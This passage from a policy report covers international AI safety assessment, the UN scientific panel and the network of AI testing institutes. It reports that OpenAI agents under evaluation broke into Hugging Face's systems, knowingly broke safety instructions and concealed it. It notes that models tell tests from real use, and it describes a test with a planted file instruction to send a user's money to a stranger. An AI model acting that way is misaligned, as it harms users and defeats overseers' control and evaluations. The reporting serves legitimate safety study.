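Governments can therefore comment on the text but cannot veto any of it. In the UN's climate process, by contrast, governments help decide what the panel studies, and they approve its summaries for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Their approval makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but a full cycle takes six to seven years, and agreement has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

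Bengio's writers also don't have to find wording that everyone accepts. Under the UK government's procedures for the report, they are to acknowledge where experts disagree and why. The report recommends no policies and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Governments take on no duty by backing it.

Britain commissioned the report and provides most of its support staff. The secretariat grew from ten people to 14 for the 2026 edition, during the first year of Trump's second term. Nine of the 14 came from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

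### Four publications and one missing country

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out before the Paris summit.

| Edition | Contributing experts | Countries that nominated advisers | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30, plus the EU and UN | Saif Khan, Commerce Department |
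| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30, plus the EU, UN and OECD | Saif Khan, Commerce Department |
| Two shorter updates, October and November 2025 | Smaller writing teams | 30, plus the EU, UN and OECD | Unclear |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29, plus the EU, UN and OECD | None |

AI developed faster than the reports were published. Writing of the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3. Bengio added a note warning that AI had gained abilities since the experts assessed its risks. In October 2025 the team began issuing "key updates" between editions. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks. The November update covered safeguards and risk management.

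The 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, it leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. One of its main warnings is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

The 2026 list of countries matches the January 2025 list except that the United States is missing. The change is easy to miss because the report describes its advisers as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if the three organisations are included. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary on Bengio's website, puts the number of nations at 29.

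Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the report but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the contents. The refusal may instead have been part of a wider retreat, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement only weeks before. The date of the decision is also uncertain. The two updates still described a panel of 30 countries, but the secretariat may have reused its standard wording.

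### The UN panel and the American vote

In September 2024, when Biden was still president, a UN advisory body recommended a UN panel and member states committed to it in the Global Digital Compact, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation over the details.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel on 26 August 2025. It provides for 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. They write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs when they see a need. Their work excludes military AI.

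The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, though the United States could have demanded one. At the same meeting, according to the UN's account, the United States insisted on a vote about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. But within a month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN debate that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes a milder State Department position, that the United States supported approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

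More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed them, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a single list. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

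The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation not to try to "regulate or stifle" important technologies, according to the UN's record of that meeting. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a protest against the UN taking up the subject at all, since an accepted account of the risks could become the basis for later rules. America's allies did not share this objection. The European Union welcomed the panel on behalf of its members and a group of other countries that included Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel. Britain also supported it, but asked the members to publish their working methods.

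### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It first met in March 2026 and had its *Preliminary Report* ready on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, from the economy and the environment to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel presented it the following week in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the same resolution had created. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

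The panel's first brief followed on 21 September and examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while under evaluation that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that the incident met all three conditions researchers had long expected a loss of control to require: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. The panel partly blamed neglected cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

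Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

The panel wrote its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, far faster than the climate panel could have, but such briefs get less scientific review than the annual reports. The Council on Foreign Relations article raises further doubts about the panel. The resolution did not set out how the panel should make decisions or approve its reports, and four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, but richer countries refused.

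### Money, mandate and American consent

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Political agreement at Bletchley Park, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Subject | General-purpose AI, and since 2026 mainly its frontier risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers and comment on drafts | Appoint the members; no approval of findings |
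| Staff and money | Mostly Britain, with help from Mila | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Who could end it | Chiefly the British government | The General Assembly, which may review the panel at its 82nd session, opening in September 2027 |

Neither body needs American consent. The United States has a veto in the Security Council but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. It has more influence over the UN panel through funding, because it is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget and the resolution requires the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources". If the United States withholds its dues, every UN office has less to spend, including those that lend staff to the panel. A cut in American contributions to the UN would not affect the British secretariat.

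The two projects overlap more than the table shows. Bengio leads the report and co-leads the UN panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the report's advisory panel in 2024 and 2025. The two projects' warnings that safeguards are lagging are therefore not independent findings.

### What the loss of American support cost

The direct loss of expertise was small. The report lost one government nominee and kept many researchers who work in the United States. Nine of the 33 writers listed for the 2026 edition were at American universities, compared with 12 of 30 in January 2025. That is a noticeable fall, but nothing connects it to Washington's decision, and the team changed in other ways too. The UN panel has two American members, the most its rules allow, according to IISD. This limit does not exclude people of other nationalities who work in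 the United States. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University under Latvia.

Companies stayed involved after the US government withdrew. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of both full reports. OpenAI, which is not on the January 2025 list of reviewers, joined them for 2026. But reviewing a draft does not require a company to reveal anything about its own models. Neither body can demand unpublished test results, and American support would not change that.

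An American nominee might still have pointed the writers to CAISI test results that officials were willing to share. This help would have been more useful after June 2026, when officials halted most of CAISI's publications.

Lost influence is probably the largest consequence of the US refusal to endorse the evidence, and the hardest to measure. According to UN panel figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States. The government that refused therefore has the most power over frontier developers. Nobody can say whether an endorsement would have changed its behaviour. The United States backed the January 2025 edition through a nominee from the Biden administration, but Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same month.

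### Evidence that governments used the findings

The best evidence comes from Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July 2026 discussion at the Brookings Institution's forum on AI cooperation. According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on both the International AI Safety Report and the state's own expert report. Participants also noted that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, where they guide efforts to track those risks.

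If both accounts are right, the international report has influenced law in the two leading AI countries, in one of them without the national government's support. But the remarks were anonymous, and the summary does not link specific clauses in the laws to specific pages of the report. Legislators used California's expert report when they drafted SB 53, so the international report may have reached them mainly through that document. The international report's connection to the Chinese law, with which it shares three broad categories, is even looser.

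Other signs are better evidence of attention than of use. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) republishes the report's findings and names the scientist who represented Australia, which is part of what governments asked the advisers to do. At the Brookings discussion, several participants thought the UN panel's report had helped extend the UN's debate from capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) to safety. That shift is incomplete. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

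None of this shows that a government reversed a decision because of either body's findings. Such a reversal would be hard to document, since officials rarely credit a decision to one report.

### Why the assessment lasted

One view is that scientific assessment survived because it binds nobody. This helps explain why countries with very different AI policies stayed. China, Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands could all nominate an adviser because doing so committed them to nothing. A UN resolution that gave the panel power to inspect companies would have been unlikely to pass without a vote.

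The US administration seems to object to international work on AI that it does not lead. It withheld its name from a report that recommends no policies and forced a vote on a panel that writes summaries, so harmlessness was not enough to win its support. It does not avoid non-binding international texts in general. In June 2026 it signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries, at a summit it hosted.

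The other view, that the assessment lasted because others host and fund it, better explains what happened next. Washington could only remove its own nominee, and the British and Canadian staff finished the report without a US nominee. CAISI's evaluations are also non-binding, but that did not protect them from the June halt. If the Commerce Department had hosted Bengio's secretariat, officials could have stopped the report the same way.

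Being hosted abroad keeps the report out of American officials' reach, but it doesn't explain why Britain kept funding it. Britain was not simply defying Washington, since it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The report is cheap by government standards, gives Britain a prominent role and creates no obligations for British companies. Its lack of binding force therefore probably matters most because it makes the report easy for Britain to keep funding.

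As of early December 2026, the international AI assessment begun at Bletchley continues, but the United States no longer takes part. The 2026 report covers fewer subjects than its predecessor, though the UN panel has taken up much of what was left out. That panel was created after January 2025, so it counts as a new measure rather than a surviving one. The report's main weakness is now its reliance on British funding, since no treaty or statute would oblige a future British government to pay for another edition.

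## The international network of AI safety institutes

In December 2025, Britain, which also hosts the International AI Safety Report, replaced the United States as head of a network of government bodies that test AI models. The Biden administration had launched the network a year earlier as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members dropped "safety" from the name when Britain took over. All ten founding members, including the United States, still belonged in July 2026, but the network had not published a joint test for a year.

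### The launch in San Francisco

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement but were not initial members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the United States confirmed Kenya as the last initial member in September 2024. The members first met in San Francisco that November, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election.

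The US AI Safety Institute was the network's first chair. The members wanted a "common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). They chose four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and sharing information with more countries. They also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility.

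Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million, mostly for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. That total counts only one year of the pledges from South Korea ($1.8 million a year for four years) and Australia (about $1.4 million a year). About a third of the total, $3.8 million, was to come from the US foreign aid agency, USAID. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID that July.

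### Why three institutes got different scores

The network published three joint testing exercises in its first eight months. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each member's role in them.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader |
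| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | Comments on the hacking results |
| July 2025 | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, Australia, the EU, France, South Korea | None |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

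The American, Singaporean and British teams got different scores for the same model on a reading test because they gave it different instructions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Americans got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had spent time refining their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Both methods are reasonable, because careful instructions come closer to showing a model's best performance and basic ones may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. Two governments could therefore publish scores about nine points apart for the same model without either making a mistake.

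Differences in national law complicated the second exercise. One prompt concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). An answer that helped someone copy the poem might therefore count as harmful in one country but not in another.

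### The test of agents

The third exercise was the largest. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the part on fraud and private information worked:

1. The institutes adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and wrote simulated tools for the agents to use. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.
2. They translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
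3. Singapore ran two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, once in each language.
4. Two other models judged what the agents had done, and so did human reviewers from the member institutes.

Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a hidden trap. For example, an agent might open a file and find an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, which a safe agent would ignore.

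Human reviewers passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks, averaged across languages, and the smaller one on about 23%. These rates don't measure only safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian reviewers found that hidden instructions were less effective in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as the models got better at the language.

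The exercise revealed several obstacles to consistent results across countries. The better of the two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government without fluent reviewers could not rely on the automatic scores. Some translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which then failed. The exercise ran only 156 tasks, once each, in every language, so a two-point difference between languages amounts to about three tasks.

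For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 puzzles and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each puzzle barely increased successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An institute that had corrected the name would have reported that the model was more capable.

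The United States took no part in the testing, although the testers used hacking-test code that CAISI had published. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and supplied the scoring method. The records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role, but nothing in them suggests that it could have repeated the test alone.

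### American attendance and the new name

The first sign of change came in February 2025, when the American delegation to the Paris summit left out the US institute's technical staff, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). But the United States stayed in the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the country among the attendees at the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after Lutnick renamed the US institute.

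The members agreed in Vancouver to keep working together despite their governments' differences, and expected Britain to take over leadership after November. Yoo (2025) reports in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that they also discussed a new name after the American and British institutes changed theirs, but that some members opposed the idea.

The members renamed their group that December at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and described Britain as "Network Coordinator".

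### Meetings and publications in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement about testing. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and explain their methods so that others can repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled. One was whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The same governments had agreed in 2024 on the qualities of a good risk assessment, so leaving this question open looks like a step back.

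The American account gave even less attention to safety. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the same words the State Department had used at the United Nations, about innovation, American values and "authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network, although the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute in November 2024.

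The members planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit that month, and they gathered in Seoul in July. There the network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, presented its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It explains how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full ability, and find faults in the test. It also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement, a lesson from the joint exercises.

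The guide leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for safety:

- red-teaming;
- tests of agents;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task.

The network said it might cover these areas later. In July its members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States still had considerable influence on the technical content, because the guide builds on a draft that NIST released for comment in early 2026.

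### The British and American institutes

Britain's Conservative government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the American one. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change came almost four months before the American one and narrowed the institute's focus in a similar way.

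| | Britain's AI Security Institute | CAISI, later CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Money in 2026 | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's number | Fewer than a third of Britain's number |
| Published work in 2026 | An engineering guide for evaluators; the network's guide and points of agreement; vulnerabilities credited to it in AI companies' reports | The draft that the network's guide builds on; an evaluation of a Chinese model; most other reviews halted in June |
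| Role in the network | Coordinator | Member; first chair and host in San Diego |

The British institute's lead is larger in funding than in staff, so it probably has more to spend per employee on computing power and outside research. Its backing also lets it commit to work months ahead. In February it said it would lead the writing of more detailed guidance later in the year, and the network had a guide by July. CAISI, by contrast, lost two directors between April and July.

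The British institute had money and permission to publish under governments of both main parties. Stable leadership does not explain the whole contrast with the US institute, since the British institute had only an interim director in December 2025. A statute does not explain it either, because both governments founded their institutes without one. The British institute still depends on companies, most of them American, to let it test unreleased models.

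### What the new name saved and what it cost

The network has never had legal force, and any member can leave. It relies on its members for staff and money, so Britain's support matters more than its title of coordinator suggests. Members use the network to meet and agree on methods, but records that Adan and colleagues completed in October 2026 show no joint exercise after July 2025. As of October 2026, the network is best described as *narrowed*. It still works on how to test models, one of its original priorities, but does much less on the risks those tests were meant to reveal.

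Dropping "safety" from the names may have helped keep the United States in the network. In February 2026 the US government declined to endorse the International AI Safety Report but publicly welcomed the network's points of agreement. However, the two documents also differ in content, since the report describes dangers and the points of agreement describe methods. The United States had also attended the Vancouver meeting while "Safety" was still in the network's title. The new name probably made membership easier to defend in Washington, but there is no evidence that the United States would have left without it.

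If the change saved the technical work, it did more to preserve the discussion of methods than the testing. The members published three joint testing exercises in eight months under the network's old name, but none in the next 15 months, for most of which it had its new name. This may be partly because a guide is cheaper to produce than a test in nine languages, and because CAISI had little money or staff to spare.

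Some cooperation on risk also survived the renaming, so critics who say it ended overstate their case. The Canadian institute's contribution in July 2026 discussed which details of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests evaluators should keep secret. Nor had the old network worked only on risk, since its first joint test was on school maths. But the members no longer publish shared tests of fraud or hacking, and their 2026 announcements do not mention the research on AI-generated content for which they had raised $11 million. The last joint test came out five months before the name changed, so the renaming seems to have confirmed a retreat from risk that had already begun.

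## Statute, national security and industry support as explanations

Legal strength alone did not decide which measures lasted. No law obliged any government to stay in the network of AI institutes, yet all ten founding members still belonged to it in July 2026. The AI diffusion rule was a binding regulation issued under a federal statute, and it never operated. The table sets out the seven cases and adds an eighth, the duty to report training runs.

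| Measure | Legal form | Who could undo it alone | Stated purpose | Industry before 2025 | Industry since | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Pledge | Each company, for itself | Manage AI risks until regulation arrives | 16 companies signed | Companies kept publishing safety frameworks; OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs | Narrowed |
| US AI Safety Institute | Departmental decision | Commerce secretary | Test models and write safety guidance | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing | More developers agreed; OpenAI asked for a bigger budget | Repurposed |
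| Chip controls on China | Agency rules, authorised by statute | BIS | Slow China's military modernisation and surveillance | Nvidia designed chips to stay under the limits | Nvidia lobbied for sales; Anthropic opposed them | Narrowed |
| AI diffusion rule | Agency rule, authorised by statute | BIS | Keep frontier training in the US and allied countries | Not yet published | Nvidia and Oracle opposed it; Anthropic defended it | Dropped |
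| State AI laws | State statute | Nobody; a legislature and governor must agree | Prevent discrimination (Colorado) or catastrophe (California, New York) | OpenAI opposed SB 1047; Anthropic gave it qualified support | xAI sued two states; many developers wanted federal rules instead | Colorado's act narrowed; states' power to legislate kept |
| International scientific assessment | Political agreement | Britain, as host of the main report | Summarise the science for governments | Several developers reviewed drafts | They continued, and OpenAI joined them | Kept, without the US |
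| Network of institutes | Political agreement | Nobody; a member can only leave | Agree on AI risks and how to test for them | No clear position | No clear position | Narrowed |
| Duty to report training runs | Executive order, using powers authorised by statute | President | Inform the government about powerful models | No common position | Not applicable | Dropped |

The label for the scientific assessment is debatable. The International AI Safety Report would count as narrowed on its own, but the UN panel has taken up much of what the report left out.

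### Statute

An authorising statute does not guarantee that a measure will survive. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the China controls, the diffusion rule and the foundry rule, under which chip factories must presume that certain chips are restricted. The Trump administration relaxed the China controls, dropped the diffusion rule and tightened the foundry rule, so the statute they shared cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

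Laws that require something did better, and the state laws are the best example. Congress tried twice to block them, and the administration has since used lawsuits, grant conditions and a proposed FTC policy against them, but it has not overturned any. A smaller, federal example is the guidance on agencies' use of AI. Two statutes require this guidance and inventories of agencies' AI systems, and OMB rewrote Biden's rules instead of abolishing them.

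Colorado's AI Act is much harder for this explanation to account for. It imposed requirements on companies, but legislators replaced it before any company had to comply. The same governor signed both the act and its replacement, so a change of party was not the reason. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer describe a federal parallel, the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks. George H. W. Bush was vice-president when it passed, yet as president he pushed for new corporate loopholes.

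Statute was not decisive, since the pledges, the institute, the scientific assessment and the network all lasted in some form without a statute of their own, while both dropped measures drew on powers that Congress had authorised. The likely reason is that officials need statutory power mainly to impose duties on outsiders, and those duties create opponents. People have less reason to attack a pledge or a working group, which imposes no duties. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of statutory backing with the effect of what each measure required.

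Studies with many more cases suggest that a statute does help. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended (59%, although the paper gives 62%). Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, after Lewis allowed for other influences such as war and unemployment.

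Lewis also found that an opposing president raised the risk of termination by about 67%, and that having one party in control of both Congress and the White House roughly doubled the risk. The AI Safety Institute faced neither condition in 2024 and both from January 2025. Multiplying the two effects gives $1.67 \times 2 \approx 3.3$, so on these figures its risk more than tripled.

Even so, the institute was more likely to survive than not. Lewis counted 251 endings over about 6,500 agency-years, or about 4% a year. At three times that rate, an agency would have about an 88% chance of surviving one year and a 78% chance of surviving two. The institute therefore needed no special protection to last until December 2026.

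Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function all changed, but not if only its name did. CAISI already has a new name and a partly new function. If the administration formally moved it from the Commerce Department to the White House, it would probably count as terminated under his method, even if the same staff went on testing the same models. The office might also be too small to appear in data like his, which leave out minor offices.

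### National security

The testing office best supports the national security explanation. It looked close to collapse in February 2025, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick then relaunched it and made security the main focus of its testing. Security agencies develop tests with it, so officials outside Commerce had reason to want it open.

The diffusion rule had an equally strong stated security purpose. Biden's officials wrote it partly to stop China from getting chips through third countries, and Trump's officials dropped it even though they shared that aim. The reporting duty also ended, although BIS had justified it on national defence grounds.

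A measure's stated purpose is a weak guide to whether it survived, partly because so many AI policies now have the same one. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, presents the whole policy as a race for global dominance with economic and security benefits. A more useful guide is who in government was using the measure. Security agencies could use the institute's tests, while BIS had not issued any licences under the diffusion rule's caps. The reporting duty had only reached the stage of a first survey and a proposed rule.

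This narrower explanation still does not fit the China controls well. The administration relaxed them despite the security case for strict limits, and revenue and trade talks seem to have mattered at least as much as military risk.

Security officials can also preserve a body while cutting part of its work. In June 2026, the national cyber director helped to halt the testing office's publications. The same month, a presidential memo told national security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The diffusion rule's control on model weights had also been meant to keep models from adversaries, so the administration kept that aim even though BIS had stopped enforcing the rule a year earlier.

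### Industry support

Companies got much of what they wanted on measures that federal officials controlled. The testing office, which developers had reason to value, stayed open. The administration dropped the diffusion rule after Nvidia and Oracle attacked it.

AI companies had less success against the states. Neither xAI's lawsuits nor the industry's campaign spending eliminated a state AI law. But Colorado and New York both weakened their laws before they took effect, which suggests that companies had more influence over what the laws required than over whether they existed.

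The failure of the reporting duty to survive is also hard to explain by its burden on industry, which was small. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, at companies that spend billions on computing. They may have minded the disclosure more than the paperwork, but judged by paperwork alone, this duty should have been among the most likely to survive.

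Industry support also did not keep the testing office's work public. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI days before news of the halt to publications. A company can support federal testing without wanting the results published.

Nvidia and Anthropic took opposite sides on both the diffusion rule and chip sales to China, so any government decision would have pleased at least one large AI company. Industry support is therefore a testable explanation only if it specifies in advance which companies count. Choosing the company with the most at stake does not always predict the outcome, since Nvidia lost the dispute over H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 and won it three months later.

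The political scientist Eric Patashnik, who studies why reforms unravel, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that interest groups usually matter more than public opinion in the long run. He expects trouble for policies that impose large, immediate losses on a few groups and spread their benefits thinly. The diffusion rule fits that pattern well, because a few chip and cloud companies stood to lose sales, while no organised group stood to gain much from slowing China's access to chips.

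California's SB 53 also burdens a few companies and spreads its benefits widely, but it has lasted so far. The burden is light, since each developer writes most of its own safety framework. The companies also cannot get rid of the law by persuading a federal official.

### How many people must agree

Another possible explanation is that the surviving measures were harder to cancel. The president or a single department could end the reporting duty and the diffusion rule, but neither could cancel a state law.

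But officials could have closed the testing office or lifted the China controls just as easily, and they did neither. Presidents also leave most executive orders in place, though they could cancel them. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* counts only about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and early 2021. Ronald Reagan made more than 360 of those revocations with a single order in 1986, which removed orders the White House called obsolete or inactive. Presidents revoked about 11% of orders in the term after the one in which they were issued. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the other party.

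In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 and concluded that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and on later political conditions. Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data and found that many of the estimated effects grew, shrank or changed direction depending on which other factors they included. The most reliable predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who issued an order and the president in office, which is consistent with the revocation of Biden's AI order.

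The historical averages may understate the present risk. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change each other's orders, counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in 2001, nine Bush orders that Obama revoked in 2009 and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked in 2017. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 presidential actions, though some were memoranda rather than orders. The manuscript also finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or high public disapproval. Trump had Republican majorities in both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, and will lose them in January 2027.

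### Measures outside federal reach

Who can cancel a measure matters more than how many people must agree to cancel it. The two usually go together, but the pledges and the International AI Safety Report are exceptions. Any company can abandon its own pledge, and Britain alone could stop funding the report's secretariat, so both would look fragile if judged by the number of people who must agree. But no American official could cancel either, and both continued.

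The executive branch could end four of the eight measures in the table by itself, and it dropped two of them, the diffusion rule and the reporting duty. It could not end the other four, and all of those still exist in some form. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but it explains only half of the cases. It does not explain why officials spared the institute and the China controls, or why companies, states and foreign governments wanted to continue with the others.

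The people who made a measure can still end it, even when the federal government cannot. *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of research on more than 800 state policies since 1900, gives some idea of the risk of repeal for state laws. The study compared proposals that narrowly passed in referendums with others that narrowly failed. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in force. So were just under 40% of those that had failed, because many failed proposals succeed at a later attempt. A smaller sample of ordinary legislation followed a similar pattern.

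The study attributes this persistence mainly to people losing interest in an issue after the vote. Policies that attract more attention afterwards are less likely to last. AI has become far more prominent since 2024, so state AI laws are probably less secure than the study's average suggests, as Colorado's was. The study also found that proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. Similarly, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and a weaker version became law a year later as SB 53.

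### Usefulness to the new government

The administration may have spared the institute and the chip controls on China because they were useful to it. The institute could assess Chinese models and warn security agencies about models' hacking abilities. The chip controls gave the White House something to trade with Beijing and a way to raise money from Nvidia.

However, the dropped measures could have been useful too. The diffusion rule would have let officials bargain with India or Malaysia over chips, as they did with the Gulf states under an older rule. Under the reporting duty, officials would have learned which powerful models were coming. Less than a year and a half after ending it, they were inviting developers to submit such models for review. Usefulness can explain why some measures survived only if "useful" means something other than "kept".

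A fair test of these explanations has to rely on evidence of what officials wanted before they made each decision. There is such evidence for the China controls, since Trump signed the 2018 statute and his administration tightened the controls in April 2025 before relaxing them. There is much less for the institute, because officials described its new mission only when they renamed it in June 2025.

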